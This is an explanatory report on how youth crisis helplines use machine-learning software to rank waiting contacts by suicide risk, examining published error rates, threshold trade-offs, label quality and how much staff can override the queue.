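# Human oversight of AI triage in youth crisis services

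## What is triage in a youth crisis service, and why is software used for it?

A youth crisis service is a helpline that children and young people in distress can call, text or message online, usually for free and at any hour. Each call, text conversation or web chat that someone starts is one contact. At busy times, contacts arrive faster than counsellors can answer them, and some of the people waiting are in much greater danger than others. Triage means sorting the waiting contacts by urgency to decide which ones counsellors answer first.

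A counsellor who stops to read every opening message in a long queue can't answer anyone in the meantime. Software can score each message as it arrives, and two text services, Crisis Text Line in the United States and Shout in the United Kingdom, rely on it to sort their queues. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Most figures come from the services themselves, and many cover people of all ages, not just young people.

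### The services and the people who work in them

Childline, a UK helpline run by the charity NSPCC, serves people aged 18 and under, and Kids Helpline does similar work in Australia. Child Helpline International's network has over 140 members in more than 130 countries, according to its *Global Voices of Children and Young People 2024 Factsheet* (2025).

Young people also use general crisis lines, which take contacts from anyone. Nancy Lublin told Tri States Public Radio (2020) that she founded one of these, Crisis Text Line, after a teenager sent a cry for help to the charity she ran, which texted teenagers about community service. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the national US line, a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and web chats.

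Some lines serve a particular group. From September 2022 the 988 Lifeline ran a separate service for LGBTQ+ youth and young adults. Its contacts rose from 1,752 in the first month to 69,571 in June 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The service closed on 17 July 2025 when its money ran out. Congress has since restored the funding, but officials were still working through the requirements in March 2026. In July 2026, PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* noted that some specialised services were still waiting for federal money already committed to them.

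The counsellor who answers may be a volunteer or a paid professional. Crisis Text Line relies on volunteers over 18 who, by Lublin's account in 2020, pass a background check and complete about 30 hours of training. Childline trains its volunteers for 12 weeks, and Kids Helpline uses professional counsellors. A supervisor, usually a mental health professional, watches live conversations and steps in when a counsellor needs help. The clinical lead, a senior clinician, is responsible for the rules everyone else follows, such as which questions counsellors ask about suicide.

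### One text conversation, from first message to last

Suppose a girl of 15 texts Crisis Text Line at one in the morning. The first two replies are automatic. They tell her that the service is connecting her with a counsellor and invite her to write a little more, as Crisis Text Line's *Text EMPATHY to 741741 to reach a Crisis Counselor* explains. Other services open in much the same way: Shout sends four automated messages, and people who text 988 answer a few brief questions first, according to Sharp HealthCare's *What Happens When You Call 988?*

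Her first few messages put her in the queue, and the software uses them to decide her place in it, which affects how long she waits. People whose messages indicate a high risk of suicide reach a counsellor in less than a minute on average, according to Crisis Text Line's *Your Safety is Our Highest Priority*. Texters in general usually wait under five minutes, and longer at busy times, according to the service's *Texting FAQs*. Both figures come from the service itself and are undated.

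The counsellor then introduces herself, sends a notice about confidentiality and asks open questions, a sequence that Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021) likens to a session with a client in person. Early on she also asks about suicide. Her questions serve to establish whether the girl is at imminent risk, a category that Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* defines by four parts:

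- the person is thinking of suicide
- they have a specific plan
- they have access to the means for that plan
- they have a timeframe of 24 hours or less.

All four must be present. A teenager's first message may contain one of them or none, so the software can only estimate what the counsellor later learns by asking.

If the girl is at risk, she and the volunteer work out a safety plan. The plan can include putting anything she could use to hurt herself out of reach, naming someone she trusts and can contact tonight, or listing things that calm her. Most conversations need nothing further. At Shout they last around 45 to 60 minutes, and the volunteer closes by asking the texter to think about what they have discussed and what might help next.

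When a plan is impossible, the service escalates by passing the contact to a supervisor, the police, an ambulance or child protection services. At Crisis Text Line, the clinical supervisor decides whether to call emergency services. The service cannot see where a texter is, so the supervisor gives the phone number to a local emergency call centre, and the authorities there locate the person. Crisis Text Line says this happens in under 1% of conversations. At Shout, a safeguarding team decides when to pass details to the police or social services, and Shout (2025) lists abuse by someone else as one reason. According to the NHS's *Shout text service* page, volunteers never close a conversation while there is an imminent risk to life.

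Services for children seem to escalate more often. Kids Helpline records a crisis intervention when a counsellor contacts emergency services or child protection authorities about a young person at immediate risk of harm, according to AAP's *Youths reach breaking point before seeking counselling*. Kids Helpline reports 5,190 crisis interventions in 2025, up from 1,483 in 2018. The 2025 figure is about 4% of its 128,998 counsellor responses that year, but it includes child protection referrals, so it isn't directly comparable with Crisis Text Line's 1%.

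### Order of arrival and order of urgency

Crisis lines have traditionally answered people in the order they arrive. In an interview with Caring Magazine, a Crisis Text Line representative compared its method to a hospital emergency room, where staff treat the most serious injuries first. In this system, called a priority queue, counsellors answer the contacts judged urgent first, regardless of when they arrived. A flag is the software's mark that a contact is high-risk.

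Ranking the queue adds no counsellors, so it only moves delay from some people to others. Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free once a minute. In order of arrival, the last person to text waits 20 minutes. If the software flags her and moves her to the front, she waits one minute and the other 19 each wait one minute longer, so the total waiting time is unchanged. Ranking therefore helps only if the people who wait longer can bear the delay. It also makes things worse for a person in danger whom the software fails to flag, because flagged people who text after her are answered first.

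The ranking makes no difference when nobody is waiting. The case for it is strongest during surges and at night. Crisis Text Line sees its largest influx of people at imminent risk between midnight and 4am.

The 988 Lifeline also directs contacts automatically, but the rules GAO describes do not put people in more danger ahead of others who are waiting. The system sends calls to a local centre based on the caller's approximate location, texts based on area code, and chats based on the zip code the person types in. If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes for a call, or five for a text or chat, the contact moves to a national backup centre.

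### How much demand, and how much goes unanswered

Demand on the 988 Lifeline has grown every year since its launch in July 2022. The line received more than 8 million contacts in 2025, according to *SAMHSA Announces $231M Funding for 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Expansion* (Kobus, 2026); SAMHSA is the federal agency that oversees the line. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. The federal budget request for fiscal year 2027 projects 11 million contacts, according to WTOP News' *988 hotline's launch is linked to thousands of fewer suicide deaths* (2026). These totals do not separate young people from adults.

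Texts put particular strain on staff. Between July 2022 and September 2025, calls to 988 rose 87% and texts rose 260%, according to GAO. In September 2025 the average call lasted about 14 minutes and the average text conversation lasted 53, partly because people pause for long stretches between messages. Some counsellors handle two or more text conversations at once, which makes up for some of the lost time. Even so, the average monthly wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, while the wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. Officials attributed the long text waits of June and July 2024 to a surge in volume after advertising campaigns and system improvements.

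In a survey published in the medical journal JAMA in May 2026, 71% of the leaders of 988 centres said their centre was understaffed, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

Childline delivered 171,320 counselling sessions in the year to March 2026, according to LBC's *Social media apps mentioned thousands of times in Childline counselling sessions*. That was about 6% more than the 162,018 delivered the year before, but down from over 250,000 in the last full year before the pandemic. Childline attributes part of the fall to moving resources to web chat and email. It limits phone calls to 20 minutes and text chats to 40 so that its volunteers can help more children, though these limits can be extended. Its service lead, Barry Larker, told the New Statesman in 2026 that "sometimes we can't get to everyone".

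Childline's figures count sessions delivered and leave out the children who never got through, so it is hard to establish how many children the service cannot get to. The New Statesman reports that a child contacts Childline every 45 seconds on average, which would come to about 700,000 contacts a year. Some children hang up from nerves as soon as someone answers, so subtracting the sessions from that total does not give the number of unanswered contacts. Child Helpline International's *Voices of Children & Young People Around the World* reports that 83 helplines worldwide received over 6.1 million contacts in 2024, of which 2.6 million were counselling contacts, and the difference between those totals does not measure unanswered contacts either.

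Published answer rates measure different things. GAO's rates cover contacts answered anywhere in the 988 network, and the unanswered remainder includes people who changed their minds or lost the connection. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026) covers only calls answered within the responsible state, so a call answered by a backup centre counts against the state even though the caller reached someone. Kids Helpline's latest published rate appears to be for 2022, when 328,424 children contacted the service, and is reported in The New Daily's *More than half of calls to Kids Helpline go unanswered* (2023).

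| Service | Period | What the share counts | Share answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988, calls | September 2025 | Calls answered anywhere in the network | About 90% | GAO |
| 988, texts | Monthly, July 2022 to September 2025 | Texts answered anywhere in the network | About 82% to 100% | GAO |
| 988, chats | Monthly, July 2022 to September 2025 | Chats answered anywhere in the network | About 70% to 99% | GAO |
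| 988, calls | June 2026 | Calls answered in the responsible state or territory | 70% to 99%, depending on the state | 988 Lifeline |
| Kids Helpline | 2022 | Children who reached a counsellor | Two in five | The New Daily |

### Three uses of AI, and how to measure the first

Besides ranking the queue, AI can hold the first conversation with a young person, before a counsellor joins or while they wait. Software can also label finished conversations by subject or level of risk, for statistics, training or quality checks. A ranking error makes someone wait too long, and an error in a first conversation gives the young person a bad reply. A labelling error affects nobody that night, but if the service uses the labels to train its ranking software, the error carries over into later queues.

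Ranking software typically gives each contact a score and flags those above a set threshold. Researchers check the flags against a later judgement of the same contacts, such as the counsellor's rating after the conversation. A high-risk contact that the software does not flag is called a missed contact, and a flagged contact that is not high-risk is called a false alarm.

Sensitivity is the share of high-risk contacts that the software flags, so low sensitivity means it misses many of them. Specificity is the share of all other contacts that it leaves unflagged, so low specificity means many false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged contacts that are high-risk, and counsellors can use it to judge how much weight to give a flag. It depends on how common high-risk contacts are as well as on the software. Where they are rare, even software with high specificity can produce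 more false alarms than correct flags, because other contacts far outnumber them.

The service chooses the threshold at which the software flags a contact. Lowering it catches more of the people in danger but also produces more false alarms, which compete with those people for the front of the queue. Raising it has the opposite effect. A single figure is never enough to judge a system, because software that flagged every contact would have perfect sensitivity but leave the service answering in order of arrival.

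## How does software decide which young person is answered first?

Ranking software is trained on a record of past contacts. Each has a training label, such as "high-risk" or "not high-risk", which is the answer the software should have given. The software learns which wording went with which label, then uses those patterns to score what a young person has written so far in each new contact.

Three services have described their systems in some detail: Crisis Text Line; the Trevor Project, a US charity for LGBTQ young people; and Kids Help Phone, Canada's national helpline for young people. Almost every figure comes from the services or from partners who helped build the software. Most of the figures date from 2016 to 2020 and describe versions that the services may have since replaced.

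### Crisis Text Line: from a word list to neural networks

Accounts of Crisis Text Line's earliest queue differ. Wallace (2016), in *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*, reported that when the service opened in 2013, counsellors read all the waiting messages and chose the person who seemed most in need. Bob Filbin, then the chief data scientist, called this slow. In a July 2017 post, Crisis Text Line describes a keyword list as its first solution. Both accounts may be right if the list marked some contacts and counsellors still chose among them.

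The list contained 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", which staff picked mostly by instinct. A program searched each texter's first few messages and moved anyone who had used a listed word to the top of the queue, highlighted in orange. The service called this Code Orange. In the Mack Institute's 2019 interview *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling*, Nancy Lublin said it connected high-risk people to a counsellor in under two minutes.

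The list made predictable errors in both directions. It flagged a texter who wrote that she was not suicidal, just depressed, because her message contained the word "suicidal". It missed a texter on his way to end his life if he described what he was doing in words that were not on the list.

#### Pointwise mutual information

By July 2017 the service had replaced the list with a model that learned from its own conversations. Staff first tried standard classification methods, but most ready-made tools suited formal writing and texters write informally. The model they built instead uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Here the two things are a word or phrase *w* in the opening messages and an outcome *c*, either high-risk or not. Crisis Text Line explained the method only in words. The standard formula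 is:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) ÷ ( P(w) × P(c) ) ]

P(w, c) is the share of past conversations that contain the phrase and had the outcome. P(w) is the share that contain the phrase, and P(c) is the share that had the outcome. A PMI of zero means the phrase and the outcome are unrelated. A positive PMI means they occur together more often than expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

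Suppose the service has 10,000 past conversations. Of these, 500 were high-risk, and 200 opened with the phrase "can't do this anymore". If the phrase were unrelated to risk, about 10 of those 200 conversations would be high-risk. The actual number is 40, four times as many, so the PMI between the phrase and high risk is log₂ 4, or 2. The other 160 were not high-risk, compared with an expected 190, so the PMI for that outcome is about −0.25. The method therefore links the phrase to high risk, even though four in five of the conversations that opened with it were not high-risk.

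PMI also overrates rare phrases. In the same example, a phrase that appeared only once, in a high-risk conversation, would score about 4.3, more than double the score of the phrase with 40 cases. Developers often ignore phrases below a minimum count for this reason. Crisis Text Line did not explain whether it did so, or how it combined the scores of several phrases into one flag.

The service tested the model on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported three results:

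- It told imminent-risk texters from others with 90.2% accuracy.
- It produced 52% fewer false alarms than the keyword list.
- Its miss rate was 13% lower than the list's.

Accuracy, the share of all contacts that the software sorts correctly, is a weak measure when high-risk contacts are rare. If one texter in 20 were at imminent risk, software that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. The other two figures are relative to the keyword list, and the service did not publish the list's error rates. If the list missed 40 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the new model would still miss about 35. The gain was clearly larger for false alarms. The service gave the example of a texter grieving for a friend who had died by suicide. The list would have sent this texter to the front of the queue, and the new model did not.

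In April 2016, Wallace reported results for an algorithm that was already live. Conversations that began with a flagged message were six times as likely as others to include thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and nine times as likely to end with the counsellor contacting emergency services. These ratios don't measure how many people in danger the algorithm failed to flag.

#### Neural networks, and a label that changed

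Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, a follow-up written after December 2017, describes a third system, an ensemble that combines the predictions of several deep neural networks. Unlike PMI, which scores each phrase separately, a neural network can take account of the words around a phrase. The service reported that this model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the service could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes.

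The 86% is a sensitivity figure, so the model missed about one such person in seven. The service gave no specificity or positive predictive value with it. In 2017, Filbin said in Caring's *A text for help* that the software could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. The two figures do not show whether the software improved because they measure different groups, as many people who think about suicide are not at imminent risk.

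The training label seems to have changed as well:

- For the PMI model, it was the counsellor's high-risk rating in a survey after the conversation.
- For the neural networks, it was the tag "Suicide" in that survey.
- In her 2019 interview, Lublin said that the service had used machine learning to ask when it had to call 911.

The software learns something different from each of these labels. A "Suicide" tag can cover anyone who talked about suicidal thoughts, which is a large group. By Lublin's figures, about 0.5% of conversations led to a 911 call, and supervisors make these calls mostly for people who cannot or will not agree to a safety plan. A girl at imminent risk who works out a plan with her counsellor would get the "Suicide" tag but would not be counted among the 911 calls.

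For example, Lublin said that a texter who mentioned being in the military was twice as likely to need a 911 call as one who wrote plainly of wanting to die, and that a 911 call was four times as likely after a crying emoji as after the word "suicide". These ratios describe which conversations ended in an emergency call. They are a poor guide to which of two waiting people is in more danger, especially for teenagers, because the figures cover texters of all ages.

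#### Where staff can step in

Once the algorithm was running, counsellors no longer saw the queue. Wallace reported that they clicked a button marked "Help Another Texter" and the system connected them to the person it had ranked as most urgent. Filbin said this took pressure off them. Counsellors also could not skip the top contact to help someone lower down. Crisis Text Line's 2017 post describes counsellors monitoring the queue around the clock but doesn't mention whether they could change the order. Neither account describes a way for a supervisor to override the ranking while someone is still waiting.

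Staff regain control when the conversation starts, and a supervisor can then step in. Afterwards, the service uses counsellors' survey answers to retrain the model, which can improve the order of future queues but comes too late to help the person whose contact the software has just misjudged.

Once the queue was hidden, counsellors stopped spending time reading messages from people they weren't about to help, and overall waits fell by roughly 30%, according to Wallace. Unlike reordering the queue by urgency, saving staff time shortens the wait for everyone. The 30% is the service's own figure from 2016, and it would not apply to a service whose counsellors never read the queue.

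#### The system in 2024 and 2025

Recent accounts confirm that the software is still in use but give little detail about it. Crisis Text Line's *The Impact of Online Crisis Volunteers* (2024) says that Crisis Text Line, Kids Help Phone, Shout and the Irish charity spunout share a platform and use machine learning and AI on it to triage conversations. The report does not specify whether all four use the same model or threshold.

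In 2025 Crisis Text Line described its triage in the first issue of Interconnected. The system identifies messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm and moves them to the top of the queue. Nearly 45% of its US texters are under 18. The article gives no error rates and doesn't identify the type of model.

The category it describes is much broader than imminent risk. About a quarter of the service's conversations involve suicidal thoughts, according to the same article. If the software flagged all of them, they would all go to the front, and at a busy hour the order within that group would matter as much as the flag. In her 2020 interview with Tri States Public Radio, Lublin said that the algorithm "stack ranks" texters by severity, which implies that it ranks every texter. It is unclear whether the current software still does this.

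### The Trevor Project: two queues and a simulated wait

The Trevor Project asks questions before it ranks anyone. Lee, Fichter and colleagues (2020), in *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow*, list four on its intake form:

- whether the young person has attempted suicide before
- whether they have thoughts of suicide
- how upset they are, from a list of options
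- what is going on, in their own words.

Lee and Fichter worked for the charity, and their co-authors worked for Google, which had given the charity $1.5 million and a team of staff for six months. According to VentureBeat, only the two questions about suicide are mandatory in web chat. The chat form also invites young people to give their sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity, which the text version does not ask for.

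The software assigns each contact to one of two queues, and counsellors take contacts from the priority queue before anyone in the standard queue. The training labels come from the clinical risk assessments that counsellors carry out and record once a conversation has begun. The developers converted each past result into the queue that the young person should have joined.

#### Building the model

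The charity could not rank contacts well with keywords, so its developers chose ALBERT, a language model that had learned general English from a large amount of web text. They trained it further on anonymised transcripts of the charity's own chats and on posts from TrevorSpace, its social network for young people. This text had no risk labels, but the model learned from it how the charity's users write, and its performance improved significantly.

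The developers then trained it on the labelled intake forms. At first the model received the free-text answer as text and the other answers as numeric codes. It did better when the developers turned the whole form into text, including questions and answers such as "Do you have thoughts of suicide? No". If a young person ticks "no" and then describes feeling hopeless, the two answers make more sense together.

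Lee and colleagues reported that the finished model outperformed a simpler one that used only some of the multiple-choice answers, but they did not publish the finished model's sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. They also compared false alarms and missed contacts across more than 20 demographic categories, and found that the model did not favour or disfavour any group more often than the previous system, which may itself have treated some groups worse than others.

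#### Judging the model by the wait

The most unusual part of the project was that it measured success by how long high-risk young people wait for a counsellor. The developers wanted to minimise this wait, so they built a simulation of the queue. It estimated average waits from the past flow of contacts, the share that were high-risk, the number of counsellors available, and the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value.

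The simulation was too slow to run at every step of training, so the developers trained the model on stand-in measures, such as its positive predictive value when the threshold was low enough to catch 80% or 90% of high-risk contacts. They then ran the simulation at every possible threshold to find the one with the shortest wait for high-risk young people.

The best threshold is usually somewhere in the middle, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 young people are waiting, 10 of them at high risk, and a counsellor becomes free once a minute. Nobody new arrives, and the high-risk young people are spread evenly through whichever queue they are in. If counsellors answered in order of arrival, the high-risk young people would wait 50.5 minutes on average.

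| Threshold | High-risk contacts flagged | False alarms | Average wait if flagged (minutes) | Average wait if missed (minutes) | Average wait for all 10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 53.5 | 28.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 58.5 | 18.5 |
| Low | 9 | 41 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

The middle threshold produces the shortest average wait, but the two people it misses wait longer than they would have in order of arrival. Because the average can improve a great deal while a few of the people the software is meant to protect wait longer, a service that tunes its software this way also needs to check the longest waits.

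#### The 79% figure

Engage for Good's *AI For Social Impact*, an award write-up of the partnership between Google and the charity, reports the system's best-known result, a 79% fall in waiting times. The figure covers texters at high or imminent risk who entered the priority queue. It leaves out high-risk young people whom the software mistakenly put in the standard queue, as well as everyone else, whose waits may have grown.

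The write-up also reports that the charity served more than three times as many high-risk and imminent-risk contacts between September and December 2020 as before the two queues were introduced. But contacts had also risen by 75% in a year, and the charity was expanding its volunteer training from about 30 people a quarter to over 100 a month, according to VentureBeat. More counsellors would have shortened waits even without the software, and more demand would have raised the number of high-risk contacts. The 79% may still reflect a real improvement for people in the priority queue, but it can't be attributed to the model alone.

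#### Staff control, and the age of the evidence

Google's *How The Trevor Project is using AI to help prevent suicide* describes the move into the priority queue as automatic. None of these accounts describes a counsellor moving a waiting contact from one queue to the other. Staff had more influence over the design. The technical team worked with the crisis services team on clinical practice, and Kendra Gaunt, the charity's data and AI product owner, recommended alerts that track a model's performance and regular reviews by experts from other teams.

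These descriptions all date from 2020 or shortly after. They are good evidence of how the charity built the system, but they may not describe how it runs in 2026, because the model, the threshold or the questions could have changed.

### Kids Help Phone: a priority flag from another service's algorithm

Kids Help Phone began its text service in February 2018 in partnership with Crisis Text Line, and had completed more than 37,000 conversations by the end of that year, according to Kids Help Phone's *Texting service went national*. AI triage was part of the service from the start, but for several years the public descriptions of it were brief. Kids Help Phone's *I'M HERE. HOW CAN I HELP?* (2019) says machine learning predicts how severe a texter's situation is, and promises high-risk texters a response in under five minutes, even at busy times. In 2023 Kids Help Phone said the software got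 high-risk texters to a volunteer "in seconds". Neither statement explains how the service measured the wait.

The fullest account is in an appendix to research on a different tool. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024), in *FAIIR*, studied 703,975 text conversations from 2018 to 2023 and explained where the priority level of each one came from. An algorithm owned by Crisis Text Line reads the young person's first few words and sets a level:

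- **High** means imminent risk, with a timeframe of 0 to 48 hours.
- **Medium** means that the person has expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Low** is for less urgent contacts.
- **"No ground truth"** is a fourth category, which the researchers do not define.

Any one of 56 English or 73 French words in an opening message automatically raises the contact to a higher priority level. Katherine Hay, then the chief executive, described the same mechanism in CTV News' *Kids Help Phone seeking help from AI tech to meet demand* (2023), saying that a trigger phrase about hopelessness or wanting to die puts the conversation at the front of the line.

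The researchers give a timeframe of up to 48 hours for high risk, but Crisis Text Line, which owns the algorithm, limits its definition of imminent risk to 24 hours. They may have been describing a Canadian setting or an older definition.

The distribution of priority levels also suggests that medium is the default for anyone the software does not rate as high. About 13% of conversations were high priority, 87% were medium and almost none were low. If medium required suicidal thoughts or self-harm, nearly every young person who texted would have expressed one or the other. Yet Kids Help Phone reports that nearly a quarter of its interactions relate to suicide, and that anxiety and stress is the most common issue in the texts. With medium as the default, there are in practice only two levels, and a child with suicidal thoughts but no trigger word could have the same priority as one worried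 about an exam.

Crisis Text Line trained its models on its own counsellors' ratings. Neither it nor Kids Help Phone has said whether the version used in Canada was trained on any ratings from Kids Help Phone's responders or on conversations in French. In its post on neural networks, Crisis Text Line asked how to tune a model to culturally specific words in other countries.

Paid supervisors monitor the text platform in real time, as they do in the United States. In 2023 the service planned to have clinical staff check its AI models by hand, as part of a partnership with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Roxana Sultan, a vice-president there, told CTV News that staff "cannot blindly follow" an algorithm and should report any output that seems wrong. Her advice was about a new tool for identifying issues, and does not show that volunteers could change the order of the queue.

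That new tool became FAIIR, which suggests labels such as "Bully" or "Grief" for a conversation. It doesn't rank the queue, although its developers mention triage as a possible later use. But FAIIR does receive the priority level as part of its input, which the developers added on the advice of experts at the service to give the model context. A wrong priority can therefore influence the labels FAIIR suggests.

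The order of the queue matters more as demand grows. Kids Help Phone handled more than 273,000 text conversations in 2025, 30% more than the year before, according to its *Rise in Overnight Demand for Mental Health Support* (2026). It received 24% more texts overnight in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The release gives no information on triage. The 2024 joint report is the latest of these accounts to confirm that the service uses AI to rank its queue, though Kids Help Phone (2025) was also prototyping a generative AI tool that would assess risk in its own conversations with young people.

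### Why a counsellor's rating is an imperfect label

All the labels these services have described come from what staff concluded or did during a conversation. This is sensible, because a counsellor who has talked to someone for 45 minutes knows far more than software can infer from three messages. But the counsellor's rating is a judgement, and the services have no routine way to learn what happened to the young person afterwards. If a boy hides his plan, or stops replying before the counsellor asks about suicide, his contact may enter the training data as an ordinary one, and the model is then trained to treat messages like his as safe.

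Usually only one person decides on the label. At Kids Help Phone, the responder who took the conversation also tags its issues, and normally nobody reviews the tags. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as time-consuming and challenging, because one conversation often involves several overlapping problems. The responders are volunteers who have just finished a difficult conversation and may have others waiting.

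Obadinma and colleagues tested how reliable such tags are. They asked 12 trained responders to review 40 conversations and compared their answers with the original tags and with FAIIR's suggestions. On average, the original tags included 56% of the issues that the reviewers identified, and FAIIR's suggestions included 82%. FAIIR can match the reviewers more closely than the tags it learned from because errors by thousands of different volunteers partly cancel out.

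Ordinary tags are probably more reliable than 56% suggests, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult conversations, including a few they thought were mislabelled. The tags also describe subjects, not levels of risk. A counsellor may well be more careful about imminent risk, which requires four specific questions, than about whether a conversation also involved loneliness. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with any figure that treats one volunteer's survey answer as the truth. A wrong label counts against software that classified the conversation correctly and in favour of software that repeated the error.

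Young people who leave the queue before reaching a counsellor get no risk rating, and those who wait longest are the most likely to leave. If the software wrongly puts a girl at imminent risk in the standard queue and she leaves after 40 minutes, no counsellor assesses her. She doesn't count as a missed contact, and the service can't use her messages to correct the model. The software's worst errors may therefore be the least likely to appear in its record. A service could estimate how many errors are missing by following up a sample of people who left the queue, where it has permission to contact them.

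### What the opening messages leave out

The software can use only what the young person has written by the time it sets the priority. For Crisis Text Line in 2017 that meant the first three messages, for Kids Help Phone the first few words, and for the Trevor Project the answers on the form. The 15-year-old who texts at one in the morning might open by writing that she had a row with her mother, then tell the counsellor twenty minutes into the conversation that she has a plan for tonight. Even a better model would have had no reason to flag her first message.

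By then she has a counsellor, so the ranking no longer matters to her. Any harm happened earlier, while she waited as an ordinary contact behind people whose messages sounded more urgent. Young people are at a disadvantage in any queue that a machine sorts by opening words if they approach the subject slowly, are embarrassed, or want to see whether the counsellor is kind before they say more.

The Trevor Project's form asks every young person about suicide before the software ranks them, which helps by giving the model an explicit answer. But Lee and colleagues found that young people who gave very similar answers could receive opposite ratings from counsellors after a full conversation. They concluded that the form answers did not match the later assessments especially well, and suggested that future work on the intake process could draw out more informative answers. However, some people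 in distress will abandon a longer form.

The other remedy is to score the contact again as new messages arrive. Crisis Text Line announced this as a goal in its post on neural networks. At that time its software read only the opening messages, and the organisation expected a later version to detect suicide risk during a conversation 5 to 10 minutes faster than a counsellor could. Its 2025 article mentions a model that predicts when a texter might disengage, so that a supervisor can step in, but doesn't mention one that revises the risk level. Rescoring could help a person who keeps writing while she waits, but not someone who sends one short message and then waits.

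## How often does the software misjudge a contact?

In an invented example, a text service receives 1,000 contacts in a day, 50 of them from people at imminent risk. Its software has a sensitivity of 86%, the figure Crisis Text Line reported for its neural networks, and an assumed specificity of 90%, because Crisis Text Line has not published one. The software flags 43 of the 50 people at imminent risk and misses seven. It also flags 95 of the other 950 contacts. Of its 138 flags, 43 are right, so the positive predictive value is 31%.

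More than two flags in three are false alarms, because there are 19 ordinary contacts for every person at imminent risk. On a night when 100 of the 1,000 contacts are at imminent risk, the same software would produce 86 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be right. It would also miss 14 people instead of seven.

The service can move the threshold. These figures are also invented, but any software of this type would show the same pattern.

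| Threshold | At imminent risk and flagged (of 50) | Missed contacts | False alarms (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 15 | 38 | 48% |
| Middle | 43 | 7 | 95 | 31% |
| Low | 47 | 3 | 228 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds four more people at imminent risk but adds 133 false alarms. The front of the queue then holds 47 people in danger and 228 who are not. This does little harm when plenty of counsellors are free, but on a busy night it could cancel much of the benefit of a priority queue. To reduce both missed cases and false alarms, the service needs a better model or more information about each young person.

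### Risk ratings at a US text service

Few researchers outside the services have measured these errors on real crisis conversations. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) used 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis and tip line app. The clients could be any age and lived in Utah, Idaho or Nevada.

SafeUT's counsellors, who are clinical social workers, had rated each conversation as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or an emergency referral. The researchers merged the last three ratings into one "higher risk" group, which made up 14.7% of conversations. Most conversations in this group were rated moderate, so it covers much more than imminent risk.

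The researchers trained two models on 80% of the conversations and tested them on 10% that neither had seen. One was a neural network also trained on 120,000 earlier SafeUT conversations. The other was a simpler model that weighed single words and pairs of words.

| Measure | Neural network | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 40% |
| Specificity | 93% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 76% |
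| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen higher-risk conversation above a randomly chosen lower-risk one. The two models have almost equal AUCs, yet the word-based model missed three in five higher-risk conversations and the neural network missed fewer than two in five. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while the other three measures describe it at a single threshold. A service has to choose a threshold, and it cannot work out from an AUC of 0.90 how many people the software will miss.

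Four reviewers then re-read the 65 conversations on which the neural network and the counsellor disagreed. Of the 32 the model had missed, they thought 17 were higher risk and 15 were not. They also thought some of the 33 false alarms were higher risk after all. The paper's table gives 13 such cases, but its text implies about 20. In 20 of the 33, the client had talked about suicide.

Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the model had learned real signs of risk despite errors in the counsellors' ratings. That is plausible, but the review could only improve the model's score, because the reviewers did not re-read conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed. If both had missed a girl's plan, her conversation would still count as correctly rated. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that accepting the reviewers' judgements would raise sensitivity from about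 64% to about 80%, which is best treated as an upper limit.

The model also read each whole conversation, including the counsellor's questions. In one example, the risk score jumped when the client said plainly that they wanted to die. The researchers intended the model as a second check on counsellors' ratings. Ranking a queue is harder because the software has to set a priority before a counsellor has asked anything.

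### Issue labels at Kids Help Phone

Kids Help Phone and the Vector Institute tested FAIIR, their labelling tool, on a much larger set of more than 225,000 conversations. FAIIR labels issues and doesn't rank the queue, so its error rates aren't direct evidence of who waits. Obadinma and colleagues report an accuracy of 94%, which means little here because most of the 19 labels won't apply to a given conversation.

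The results for the "Suicide" label are more informative, and they show the threshold trade-off on real conversations. The researchers counted a label as correct if the responder had also chosen it:

- At a threshold of 0.5, FAIIR found 73% of the conversations that responders had labelled "Suicide", and 75% of its own "Suicide" labels were correct.
- At a threshold of 0.25, it found 87% of them, but only 63% of its labels were correct.

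The researchers preferred the lower threshold because it missed fewer critical issues, and they considered a few irrelevant labels acceptable in return. FAIIR did less well on abuse, which can lead a service to contact child protection. At the lower threshold it found 79% of conversations labelled as physical abuse and 70% of those labelled as emotional abuse, but only about a third of its labels for either were correct.

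The researchers also compared FAIIR's performance across the priority levels that Crisis Text Line's algorithm had given conversations, and concluded that it varied little. This was true of the average across all labels, but at the 0.5 threshold FAIIR found 86% of the "Suicide" conversations that the algorithm had rated high priority and only 65% of those it had rated medium.

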